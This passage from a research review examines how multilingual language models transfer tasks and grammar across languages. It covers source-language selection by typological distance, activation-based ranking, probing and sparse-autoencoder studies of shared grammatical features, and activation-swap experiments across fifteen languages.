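The baseline was to use English every time. To compare the methods, Ng and colleagues measured performance loss, the share of the best possible score that a developer gives up by following a method's first recommendation:

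performance loss = 100 × (best score − score with the chosen source) / best score

If the best source gives a score of 80 and the chosen one gives 68, the loss is 100 × (80 − 68)/80 = 15%. The same 12-point difference would be a 50% loss if the best score were 24. Ng and colleagues prefer this relative measure because the same difference matters more when the best score is low. Their figures therefore aren't comparable with those of Blaschke and colleagues, who reported the difference in points.

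### Where distances win and where they lose

The table gives the average performance loss, in percent, for XLM-R on the five tasks with the most target languages. Lower is better.

| Choice of source | Topics, SIB-200 | Topics, Taxi1500 | Tagging | Parsing | Names, WikiANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always English | 13.0 | 44.9 | 24.8 | 35.8 | 21.8 |
| Typological distance | 27.6 | 46.0 | 24.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
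| Best single distance | 23.9 (ancestry) | 39.1 (geography) | 19.6 (vocabulary) | 27.3 (vocabulary) | 15.3 (vocabulary) |
| Average of six distances | 27.9 | 29.9 | 15.7 | 27.1 | 13.4 |
| Trained ranker (LightGBM) | 24.9 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 23.8 | 14.5 |

Distances were usually worth using, but typological distance gave the lowest loss in only one of the 18 combinations, finding names in WikiANN with mT5. Even in parsing, it did worse than ancestry and vocabulary. Blaschke and colleagues got a different result, perhaps partly because they used only syntactic features. The success of the averages and the trained rankers isn't clear evidence for typology either, since both also use ancestry, geography, script, vocabulary and Wikipedia size, which is closer to a measure of resource level than of language structure.

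The clearest failure was topic classification on SIB-200 with XLM-R. Always using English as the source gave a loss of 13.0%, while choosing the source by ancestry, the best of the distances, gave 23.9%. In raw scores, English fell 6.7 points short of the best source and ancestry fell 12.2 points short. The averages and the trained rankers also did worse than English.

The large pool of candidates may explain this. With 176 possible sources, the closest relative of a language with little text is often another language with little text, which XLM-R may represent poorly. English is seldom close, but XLM-R represents it well enough to learn the task from it. That would fit the finding by Blaschke and colleagues that multilingual BERT's accuracy on the same dataset depended on which languages were in its pretraining data.

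However, English isn't generally a safe source for topic classification. With mT5 on the same dataset, choosing the source by any of the distances worked better than using English. On Taxi1500, which had only 32 candidate sources, English lost 44.9% with XLM-R and 57.2% with mT5.

The plain average of all six distances is a fairer test against English than whichever method turned out best, because choosing a method after seeing the results makes the distances look better than they are. The average did significantly better than English in 7 of the 15 combinations where English was an available source, significantly worse in 2, and about the same in 6. LightGBM did better in 9, worse in 1, and about the same in 5.

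A developer who can do several training runs needs a good shortlist, and a method that makes a good first choice may not produce one. On SIB-200 with XLM-R, ancestry had the lowest loss of any distance-based method. But Ng and colleagues estimate that a developer following its ranking would need to try 139 of the 176 languages for a 90% chance of including a language within 5% of the best. With the neural network's ranking, 31 would be enough, although the network's first choice was worse on average.

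The choice of method matters most for low-resource languages, where developers most need help. With single distances, the average loss was between 12.5 and 36.6 percentage points higher for low-resource targets than for high-resource ones, while with LightGBM it was slightly lower for low-resource targets. Much of the gap for single distances arises because loss is measured relative to the best available score. On Taxi1500 with mT5, that score averaged 69.6 for high-resource targets and 24.3 for low-resource ones, so the same shortfall in points is a relative loss almost three times as large. Measured in points, single distances and averages were not significantly worse for low-resource languages, but using English as the source was, by 4.8 points.

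Trained rankers need transfer results from the task in question. When Ng and colleagues trained LightGBM on other tasks and applied it to Taxi1500, its loss with XLM-R rose from 10.0% to 49.6%, worse than always using English. Among the distance-based methods, trained rankers gave the lowest loss in 8 of the 18 combinations when they had results from the same task, but in only 4 when they did not. For a new task, Ng and colleagues recommend the average distance.

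### Comparing languages inside the model

A language distance from a database is the same for every model, but models differ greatly in how well they handle a given language. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense, 2025) therefore ranks source languages by the model's own activations. Its method, NN-Rank, runs unlabeled text in the target language and all the candidate source languages through a model and saves the activations from a middle layer. For each target-language token, it finds the five source tokens with the most similar activations and gives a vote to the language of each, then ranks the source languages by their total votes.

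For the French word *probablement* ("probably"), the closest tokens in multilingual BERT were its equivalents in Italian, English, Slovenian, Catalan and Portuguese. Only some of these resemble the French word in spelling, so the method detects more than shared spelling.

NN-Rank ranked source languages better than LangRank did, by up to 36 NDCG points in part-of-speech tagging and 18 in named entity recognition. The gains in task accuracy were often smaller. In one tagging comparison with XLM-R, NN-Rank scored 61 NDCG points and LangRank scored 37, but the average accuracy from each method's top five source languages was 78% for NN-Rank and 76% for LangRank. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that NN-Rank did worse for languages that the model represents poorly.

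Ng and colleagues tested a version of NN-Rank that used 100 Bible verses and activations from multilingual BERT. On the languages with a Bible translation available, it had a lower loss than the average distance in 10 of the 18 combinations. LightGBM had a lower loss than NN-Rank in 12 of them. NN-Rank was weakest on low-resource targets. Replacing text from the task with Bible verses is more likely to have hurt its results than using multilingual BERT to choose sources for XLM-R. Ebrahimi and colleagues often got better rankings for XLM-R from multilingual BERT's activations than from XLM-R's own.

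The case against linguistic distance is stronger in a study of in-context learning, where the prompt contains solved examples and the model's weights don't change. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six generative models with up to 4 billion parameters on seven tasks. They put four examples in one language into the prompt, followed by a question in another, and repeated this for all pairs among up to 18 languages.

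They then compared the scores with the languages' similarity in syntax, ancestry and sounds, and with their overall similarity across URIEL's features. A few combinations of task and model showed low to moderate correlations, but with no consistent pattern. They also used translations of the same sentences to measure how similarly each model represents two languages. Centered kernel alignment, the measure they used, is high when sentences with similar activations in one language also have similar activations in the other. It correlated with the scores substantially more strongly than linguistic similarity did, although the strength of the correlation varied by task and model.

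### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In the comparison by Ng and colleagues, activations predicted task performance about as well as the average of six distances did, and typology alone was rarely the best predictor. Neither study shows that grammar alone predicts task performance better than a model's representations do.

The studies also tested different kinds of learning. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while examples in a prompt may only show the model which task to perform. If the model can already do the task in Telugu, the language of the examples might matter little. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) suggests that the kind of learning matters more than the type of model. It fine-tuned large language models in one language and measured how much they improved in another. Languages whose syntax was closer to that of the training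 language tended to gain more, and syntactic distance was a stronger predictor than distances based on sounds. The features included imputed values, so some of the association may reflect shared ancestry.

The outcome measures differ too, and this could explain much of the disagreement. Ng and colleagues compared sources for one target at a time. Philippy and colleagues calculated correlations over all language pairs at once, so their scores also reflect how well the model handles each target. English scores high as a target and Telugu scores low, whatever the source language. Those differences can hide a small effect of linguistic similarity, and they can also strengthen the correlation with internal similarity if the languages a model handles best have the most similar representations. Repeating the analysis separately for each target would show how much of internal similarity's advantage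 remains.

Philippy and colleagues also report that languages that do well as targets are poor sources, with a correlation of −0.93, but their scoring method can produce a negative correlation by itself. They scored each source by its average over all targets except itself. Suppose three target languages always score 90, 60 and 30, whatever language the examples are in. The first language has a source score of (60 + 30)/2 = 45, and the third has (90 + 60)/2 = 75. The easiest target looks like the worst source even though the source made no difference. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that low-resource languages are better sources. In the direct comparison, low-resource sources also did better, but only by about 0.12 standard deviations.

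The figures for individual targets avoid this problem. The target language was its own best source in about 24% of cases, and English was the worst source in about 16%. Given the number of languages in each task, chance alone would produce roughly 9% for each. Examples in the target language therefore seem to help, but much less reliably than developers might assume.

### Closer representations do not always help

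Even if similar activations predict transfer, making them more similar may not improve it. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this by training XLM-R further on translated text in four language pairs, such as German and English or Japanese and Kazakh, to make its activations for the two languages in each pair more similar. Some versions aligned sentences, some aligned tokens, and some did both. They then fine-tuned the models on English examples of tagging or topic classification and tested them in nine languages.

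The extra training generally made the activations more similar. It also improved sentence retrieval, which tests whether a model can match a sentence with its translation. Researchers have also used this test to predict how far training against toxic output carries over to other languages. Task performance barely changed. When Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, tagging accuracy started at 72% and changed by −3 to +4 points, while topic accuracy started at 88% and changed by −4 to +1 points.

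The effects were larger when they froze the model and trained only a final classification layer. Aligning only sentences then raised topic accuracy by 10 to 15 points from 72%, while aligning only tokens lowered it by 6 to 20 points. Aligning only tokens was the one version that generally failed to bring eighth-layer activations closer together, so its poor results don't show that greater similarity hurts. Even the largest gain brought accuracy only to about 87%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model without alignment.

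Veitsman and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradients, which indicate how training on an objective would change the model's weights. The gradients for tagging were often almost unrelated to those for alignment, or pointed the opposite way, so learning to tag could undo some of the alignment. The gradients for topic classification agreed with alignment more often. The experiment used one encoder and one alignment method, but it shows that similarity can increase without transfer improving. The correlation that Philippy and colleagues found may therefore arise because both similarity and performance depend on how well the model learned each language.

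### Learning the language or learning the test

After training in the source language, a model may improve in the target language for reasons that have little to do with either language. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) examined this in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, a paper from the ACL 2026 student workshop. They fine-tuned seven generative models, of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on multiple-choice reading questions in six Arabic dialects. They then tested the models in Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese, which are Semitic languages like Arabic, and in Japanese, Korean and French, which are not.

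OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B improved by 33.5 points on average, and the gains extended beyond Arabic's relatives. It gained 44 points in Hebrew, 33 in French and 22 in Amharic. Models that already did well hardly changed. Letting GPT-OSS-120B reason before answering, without any Arabic training, raised its average by 41 points. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the model could already understand the passages, and that fine-tuning mainly taught it to express its answer in the required format.

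After adjusting for each model's starting score, Semitic languages gained 8.2 points less than the others. Amharic, the lowest-resource language in the test, pulls the Semitic average down, so this result probably doesn't mean that being related to Arabic hurts. In the two GPT-OSS models, Hebrew and Maltese closed about as much of the gap to a perfect score as the unrelated languages did. With one source language and 100 questions per target, the experiment could also miss a small benefit of relatedness. It does show that a large gain after fine-tuning isn't enough to establish that knowledge moved between related languages.

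This problem affects comparisons between source languages less, because the model learns the same format from every source. Ng and colleagues compared how well different sources work for the same target, and format learning can't easily explain those differences.

### Most of the evidence comes from older encoders

Large comparisons need hundreds of training runs, so researchers have mostly used small models. Blaschke and colleagues relied partly on multilingual BERT, Ebrahimi and colleagues used multilingual BERT and XLM-R, and Ng and colleagues used XLM-R and mT5. All three models date from 2020 or earlier. Multilingual BERT and XLM-R are encoders, and mT5 is an encoder-decoder. Ng and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test decoder-only models, the type behind current chatbots. Studies of generative models cover far fewer languages, and their results on linguistic distance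 are mixed.

Generative models can also fail in ways that classifiers can't, such as language confusion, in which a model answers in a different language from the one the user asked for. Philippy and colleagues found that neither linguistic similarity nor activation similarity predicted language confusion well, with all correlations below 0.3.

Task scores may also be too broad an outcome for typology to predict. Answering a question about a passage takes vocabulary, factual knowledge and familiarity with the format as well as grammar. Boguraev and colleagues found that typological distance was a significant predictor of transfer for individual grammatical mechanisms.

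## Evidence for shared representations of grammar and meaning

Researchers have searched model activations for representations of grammar and meaning that languages share. Most looked for a common form across a varied set of languages. Only a few measured whether the similarity weakens as typological distance grows.

### What the early probes found

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, tested whether the model represents sentence structure in the same way in 11 languages. In "Anna reads books", both nouns are linked to the verb they depend on, so *Anna* and *books* are two steps apart. The probe is a matrix B, and training adjusts it until it turns the activations h of two words into the number of steps between them:

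number of steps between words i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

When Chi and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same language, it placed 76.8% of the links correctly on average. A probe trained only on the ten other languages placed 70.4% correctly, compared with about 55% for the better of two simple baselines. Much of the structure is therefore in a form common to these languages. The weakest case was Chinese, where the probe trained on other languages beat the baseline by 7 points, while a probe trained on Chinese beat it by 22.

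Chi and colleagues chose languages from several families but did not measure the distances between them. They did test one typological difference, the order of noun and adjective, using French because it has both orders. Probes did about as well on the unfamiliar order as on the familiar one. Those trained on languages that nearly always put the adjective first, such as English and German, found the link between the two words 84% of the time when the French adjective came first and 86% when it came second. Those trained on languages that put the noun first scored 87% and 88%.

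Multilingual BERT's activations reflect how a language marks the subject of a verb that has no object. In "The lawyer chased the dog", the lawyer is the subject and the dog is the object. In "The lawyer arrived", English treats the lawyer as a subject again, but Basque gives this noun the same case as the dog in the first sentence. Linguists call the Basque pattern ergative, and Hindi and Urdu follow it in part. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers in 24 languages to tell subjects from objects in multilingual BERT's activations, using only sentences that have both. When they tested each classifier in the other languages, it was right 82.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

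Papadimitriou and colleagues then tested the classifiers on nouns in sentences like "The lawyer laughed", which were left out of the training data. Classifiers trained on Basque, Hindi and Urdu were more likely than the rest to label these nouns as objects, even in other languages. So the classifiers transferred well but still reflected some of their source language's grammar. The researchers had only three languages of this kind, and they measured this one feature instead of overall typological distance.

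The same classifiers' success in new languages may come partly from meaning, since the one who acts is usually a living being in any language. They were more likely to call a noun a subject if it referred to a person or animal, and they were unsure about the subjects of passive sentences. Chi and colleagues also say that their probing methods can't support causal claims, and that for some language pairs they can't tell shared structure from shared tokens.

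Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, looked for individual neurons (single entries in the list of activations) that languages share. They covered 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, such as number, tense and case. For each language and category, they found the 50 neurons that best predicted the category. On average, two languages shared about 20% of these neurons, whereas two random sets of 50 from multilingual BERT's 768 would share about 6.5%. The overlap for number was statistically significant in 40% to 74% of language pairs, depending on the model. That share was 10% to 18% for case and at most 7% for mood.

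This study did measure typological similarity, using URIEL's syntactic features. For most categories, languages with more similar syntax shared more neurons. But the overlap was also higher between closely related languages, and it correlated very strongly with the amount of training text. The correlation with syntax was highest for animacy, which in this sample is almost exclusively a Slavic category, so shared ancestry could explain that correlation just as well.

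Reading information from neurons does not show whether those neurons affect the model's output. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) measured neurons' causal effects and found similar patterns across related languages. Most of its languages were Indo-European, so it tests whether closely related languages share neurons but provides little evidence about distant ones.

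### Splitting activations into internal features

Neurons are awkward units for such experiments because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Changing that neuron to alter how the model handles one of these would disturb how it handles the others.

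A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for cleaner units. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations from one layer. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each list of activations x from a large stock of directions v, using as few of them at a time as possible:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here b is a constant, and each f is the strength of one direction. On any given token, nearly all of these strengths are zero. Finally, the researchers check which texts activate each direction. One might be active on plural nouns, for example, and another on past-tense verbs. Researchers call these directions features, but they are unrelated to the typological features in databases, so "internal features" is a clearer name.

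A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder approximates what the layers compute. At each layer, the transcoder converts the input to the feed-forward network into a small number of active features, then uses them to predict the output of that network and the later ones. Researchers can trace the connections from the input words through these features to the next token, producing a map called an attribution graph. Both tools leave some of the model's activity unexplained.

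### Grammatical concepts in Llama 3 and Aya

Brinkmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Aya-23. More than 90% of Llama 3's training text was English, while Aya-23 was designed for 23 languages. The experiments covered those 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the languages as typologically diverse but did not measure the distances between them.

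They trained a separate probe for each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender, tense or case. They then estimated how much each internal feature contributed to a probe's answer, and listed the 32 most influential features for each probe. For the same concept, the lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, so a balanced training mix does not seem necessary for languages to share features.

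To test whether the probes depended on the shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages. The average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as far, to 64%. The second result is more informative, because the first test counts a feature as shared even if it is only on the lists of two closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. The abstract describes the drop as "near-chance", although 61% is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

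This experiment only affected the probes, so Brinkmann and colleagues also intervened while the model was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. They picked one shared feature per concept and set it to a multiple of its highest normal value as the model generated each token. If the feature stands for past tense, a sentence in the present should come out in the past, whatever the target language. They scored the result by using the probes to compare the translation with one made without the intervention.

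A single feature was often enough to change the intended concept, though not for every concept, and the other concepts rarely changed. The researchers had to choose the features by hand and tune the strength for each concept and language, and some translations became nonsense. The test therefore shows that one direction can control the same piece of grammar in several languages, but not that the model normally relies on that direction equally in all of them.

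The autoencoders may also make the models look more multilingual than they are. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on mostly English text, so they were less likely to learn features specific to languages such as Turkish or Chinese. When the researchers replaced Llama 3's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 93% of its predictive performance in English and 81% in Chinese. Some of what the reconstruction missed could be language-specific.

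### Changing the training mix

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, avoided this bias by training their transcoders on equal amounts of activations from five languages: English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They also trained the language models themselves, which let them vary the share of English in the training data from 90% down to 20% and divide the rest equally among the other four. Their main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. They trained one further model without English.

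For each internal feature, they counted how often it was active in each language and calculated the entropy of the result, the same measure that researchers use for word order:

multilingual score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the feature's activity in each of the five languages. A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, one equally active in only two scores 0.43, and one active in a single language scores 0.

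In every mix, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again toward the end. The model without English had the same pattern, with a peak in the fifth and sixth layers. Harrasse and colleagues also found it in Llama-3.2-1B, but not in their own four-layer models, which may be too shallow. However, a high score means only that a feature is active in several languages, so a feature that marks the start of a sentence could score as high as one that stands for a concept.

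As the share of English in the training mix rose, the overlap between the other languages' language-specific features and those of English increased from 77% to 84%. In the attribution graphs of the model with 90% English, the late group of English features was sometimes missing. English also had fewer features active on most of its tokens. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English becomes the default output, so the model needs a signal mainly when it should produce another language.

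Turning off one language's late language features and adding another's moved the word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but bringing it to first place usually took further changes. The five languages vary somewhat in family and script, but the analysis doesn't relate sharing to typological distance.

### English, concepts or separate neurons

These results bear on a dispute over what the middle layers contain. In one account, the model works internally in English. Most of the evidence for this comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to a middle layer to see which token it would produce at that point. According to Harrasse and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wendler and others found that Llama 2's middle layers favored English tokens before the later layers switched to the target language. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites several studies that also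 support this account, and *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds that inserting English representations can improve performance in other languages.

The logit lens can only show the token nearest to a model's internal representation, so even an idea that belongs to no language would appear as a word from some language. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a similar readout to a model processing audio clips, with prompts entirely in English. About 53% of the top readings were English words and 39% were Chinese. For a music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. If the model translated everything into English, we would not expect Chinese words in these readings.

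In the rival account, the middle layers hold concepts that are independent of any language. *Separating Syntax from Language* describes experiments in which researchers changed the language of an output without changing the concept, and vice versa. The best evidence is probably the model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English, because it developed the same shared middle layers even though it had no English to translate into.

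The two accounts can be reconciled. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes a view in which the concept space itself leans toward English, without any translation step. That would explain why shared layers develop without English and why other languages' features overlap more with English features as English's share of the training text grows. It also fits Brinkmann and colleagues' conclusion that the common code consists of concepts, probably biased toward the way English handles them.

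A third line of research emphasizes neurons that are active mainly in one language. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) tracked how these neurons developed by examining the multilingual model BLOOM-560M at different points in training. Early on, a probe could identify the language of a text almost equally well from any layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and dipped again in the middle layers, but remained high in the last layers. Over the same period, the neurons that best detected a given concept became more alike across languages. When the researchers manipulated concept neurons they had found with Spanish text, the model produced related text in English.

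Riemenschneider and Frank think limited capacity pushes the model to replace separate representations with shared ones. If so, a language with little training text might keep separate representations for longer. They trained a second model themselves on 16 languages, which they chose to cover several families and scripts.

Relatedness also affects the language-specific part of a model's representations. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that the directions for languages in the same family cluster together, with more closely related languages nearer each other. *LangFIR* (2026) cites a similar result for directions that researchers use to switch a model's output language. Related languages also share vocabulary and spelling, so these clusters are weak evidence about grammar.

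### Facts that some languages do not reach

A model can share a concept across several languages but reach it correctly in only some of them. In *Bridging the Language Gap* (AAAI 2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues studied questions that take two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. When asked in English, Qwen2.5-7B went from Faris to the United States to Washington, but in Italian it went from Faris to Canada and answered Toronto.

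Sun and colleagues traced the neurons and attention heads behind such answers in eight languages. They did not compare the languages by typological distance. Many of the neurons were the same in several languages, including one for the United States. Most of the important attention heads were also shared, and English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic had seven of their top ten in common. In the Italian example, a head that picked out America in English picked out Canada. When the researchers strengthened the neurons for America and suppressed those for Canada, the model answered Washington in Italian. They could also change the language separately, and got a correct answer in Chinese to an Italian question by activating neurons specific to Chinese and suppressing those specific to Italian.

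They then retrained only the 40 most important heads, on 2,000 Japanese examples. Average accuracy over the eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, with gains in all of them. This is limited support for their explanation, because retraining 100 heads from the bottom of the ranking raised the average to 17.6%, about two thirds of the gain. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on the heads they had identified. Accuracy in English was only 23% before retraining, and the model may not have learned the facts needed for the many questions it got wrong in every language.

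The gains did not obviously depend on how closely related the languages were. Training the 40 heads on Arabic examples improved Vietnamese by 5.6 points and Hebrew, a relative of Arabic, by 1.5. Hebrew gained little from any source language, which suggests that the target language mattered more than its closeness to the source.

### Similar geometry in separate models

All the models so far learned several languages at once, which alone could push the languages into a common form. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) instead compared models that had each learned only one language. Their nine main models had the same architecture and comparable amounts of training data, but separate vocabularies and texts. For each of the 36 pairs of models, the researchers gave one model sentences and the other their translations, then compared the activations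 using centered kernel alignment. The average similarity in the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so the translations no longer matched. For five larger models from different research groups, the corresponding averages were 0.71 and 0.18.

Zhou and colleagues did measure typological distance. URIEL's syntactic distance was the strongest single predictor of similarity, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Similarity was 0.82 between English and German, for example, and 0.64 between Chinese and Arabic. Syntactic distance still improved the prediction after they accounted for how well each model had learned its language. Because the models had comparable amounts of data, this is better evidence for typology than the neuron overlap that Stańczak and colleagues found, which was greater for languages with more text.

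This evidence is limited because the 36 pairs come from only nine languages, most of them well-resourced and many of them Indo-European, and because the analysis did not separate the effect of syntax from that of shared ancestry. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) helps with the ancestry problem because it reports the same tendency in a controlled setup, where the researchers could set how similar two languages were in structure. The models' activations were more similar when the languages' structures were more similar, even when separate models learned the two languages.

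Zhou and colleagues also tested whether one model could use another's activations. They took matching sentence activations X from one model and Y from the other, and looked for the rotation W that brings them closest together:

minimize ‖XW − Y‖², where W may only rotate or reflect

After the rotation, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. The researchers then used the same rotations on facts about capital cities. While a German model processed a sentence about one country, they replaced its activations for the country's name with rotated English activations for another country. In 85% of cases, this made the other country's capital more likely as the answer. Activations from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random activations did so in about half. These percentages include any rise in probability,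 even if the other capital did not become the model's top answer.

Without the rotation, the English activations did worse than random ones. The models' representations are therefore similar but not shared, like the mechanisms in the separate English and Chinese models that Zhang and colleagues compared. Two languages inside one multilingual model could also have a high similarity score without sharing representations. The translation experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues is stronger evidence of sharing because the same direction worked in several languages without rotation.

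## Moving a grammatical mechanism from one language to another

Boguraev and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether typology predicts shared mechanisms. They tested whether an activation swap developed in one language also works in another, repeated this across fifteen languages, and compared the results with typological distance.

### Three constructions, fifteen languages

Each experiment uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect and call for different next words.

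| Construction | Languages tested | English example pair | Expected next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | The man near the cabinet… / The men near the cabinet… | *is* / *are* |
| Gender agreement of pronouns | 13 | James lied because… / Mary lied because… | *he* / *she* |
| Filler–gap dependency | 7 | I know that she saw… / I know what she saw… | *the* / a full stop |

In "I know what she saw", *what* is the object of *saw*, but English moves it to the front of the clause and leaves a gap after the verb. Linguists call *what* the filler. The sentence can end after *saw*, whereas "I know that she saw" still needs an object.

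The number agreement test covers eleven European languages and Farsi. The gender agreement test covers ten European languages plus Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The filler–gap test covers only English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian.

Two of the four models, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters, 61 languages) and Tiny Aya (3.4 billion, more than 70), were built for many languages. The other two are general-purpose Llama 3.2 models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Accuracy on the sentences was at least 90% in 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction. It was below 80% only once, for the smaller Llama on Bulgarian number agreement.

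### How the swap works

If researchers replace all the activations at some point in a sentence, they replace everything the model has stored there, not just the concept they are studying. Swapping single neurons is more precise, but a concept may be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction that runs across neurons. In a toy network with two neurons, swapping a single neuron gave the wrong output, but swapping along axes rotated by 20 degrees gave the right one every time.

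Boguraev and colleagues applied the method as follows:

1. They ran the model on a base sentence, "The man near the cabinet", and a source sentence, "The men near the cabinet". They saved the activations of both at one layer and one position, such as *cabinet*.
2. They picked a starting direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activations, with a length of 1.
3. They changed the base activations so that their value along this direction matched the source's, left the rest alone, and let the model continue.
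4. They checked how probable *are* had become and adjusted the direction to make it more probable. The model's own weights stayed fixed.
5. After 100 rounds of adjustment, with four pairs in each, they froze the direction and tested it on 100 new pairs.

With b for the base activations, s for the source activations and a for the direction, the swap is:

new activations = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the direction a is (0.6, 0.8), the base activation b is (1, 0) and the source activation s is (0, 2). The base's value along the direction is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the source's is 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The difference is 1, so the result is (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). The result has the source's value of 1.6 along the direction and keeps the base's value of 0.8 along (0.8, −0.6), which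 is at right angles to the direction.

To test Italian, Boguraev and colleagues took the direction they had learned in English and, without training it further, swapped activations along it between "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola" ("the man/the men near the table"). Since only the direction came from English, the swap should turn *è* ("is") into *sono* ("are") only if the model marks number along much the same direction in both languages. They learned a separate direction for nearly every combination of model, layer, language, construction and position, about 10,000 in all.

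### Measuring the effect

The measure of success comes from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a set of English grammar tasks for comparing methods of this kind. It combines how strongly the model preferred the base word before the swap with how strongly it prefers the source word afterward:

odds = log [ (p(*is*) / p(*are*) before the swap) × (p(*are*) / p(*is*) after the swap) ]

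Suppose the model gives *is* a probability of 60% and *are* 6% before the swap, and 10% and 40% after it. The odds score is log(10 × 4), or about 3.7 with natural logarithms. A swap with no effect scores 0. For each position in the sentence, Boguraev and colleagues kept the average score from the layer where the swap worked best.

A method that searches for any direction that changes the output can succeed too easily. When Arora and colleagues replaced the correct next words with *dog* and *give* and trained new directions, the method learned to produce those words too. In one billion-parameter model, it scored 10.7 on the real tasks, while directions from ordinary probes scored 3.7. After they subtracted the scores on the nonsense *dog* and *give* task, the method scored 3.3 and the probes scored 4.2.

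Boguraev and colleagues therefore used three controls:

- **Random labels.** They measured the effect on unrelated words, such as *dog* and *give*, where the swap should not work.
- **Other constructions.** They tried each direction on the other two constructions, for example using the number direction on pronouns. This should not work either.
- **New labels.** They kept the sentences but measured the effect on *has* and *have*, which the direction had never been trained to produce. Here the swap should work, because the verb still has to agree. For the filler–gap sentences, the new labels were *a* and a comma. They found no suitable replacement for *he* and *she* across languages.

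Their random-label control is easier to pass than the nonsense task in *CausalGym*, because they applied directions they had already trained to nonsense words, while Arora and colleagues trained new directions on such words. Passing the control shows that a direction does not promote arbitrary words, but it doesn't show how easily the method could have learned an arbitrary link. Testing in other languages partly makes up for this, since a direction that depended on some quirk of the English sentences would probably not work in Bulgarian.

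Researchers also disagree about whether a successful swap reveals how the model normally works. Suppose the activations are (0, 0) for a singular subject and (2, 0) for a plural one. The first number differs between the sentences but has no effect on the output. Raising the second would make *are* more likely, but it is 0 in both. A swap along the diagonal between the two axes changes the singular activations to (1, 1). Because the second number is no longer 0, the model produces *are*, although it never uses that number to track plurals. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found cases like this in real models and called them an interpretability illusion.

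In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded that this definition would also reject explanations most people would accept, and that the reported cases result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. In any case, the concern applies less to the multilingual experiment, because Boguraev and colleagues swapped the activations passed from layer to layer. Makelov and colleagues found the problem inside feed-forward networks and argue that it is less likely in those activations.

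### Transfer across languages and within families

Directions learned in one language generally worked in the others. In all 36 combinations of model, construction and position, transfer was significantly higher than in the controls, which used random labels or other constructions. It was higher than the controls even between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation.

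The position where swaps worked best also shifted in a similar way in all the languages, from near the word that differs (such as *man* or *men*) in the early layers to near the word to be predicted in later layers. This would be expected if the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural and carries that information forward to the verb.

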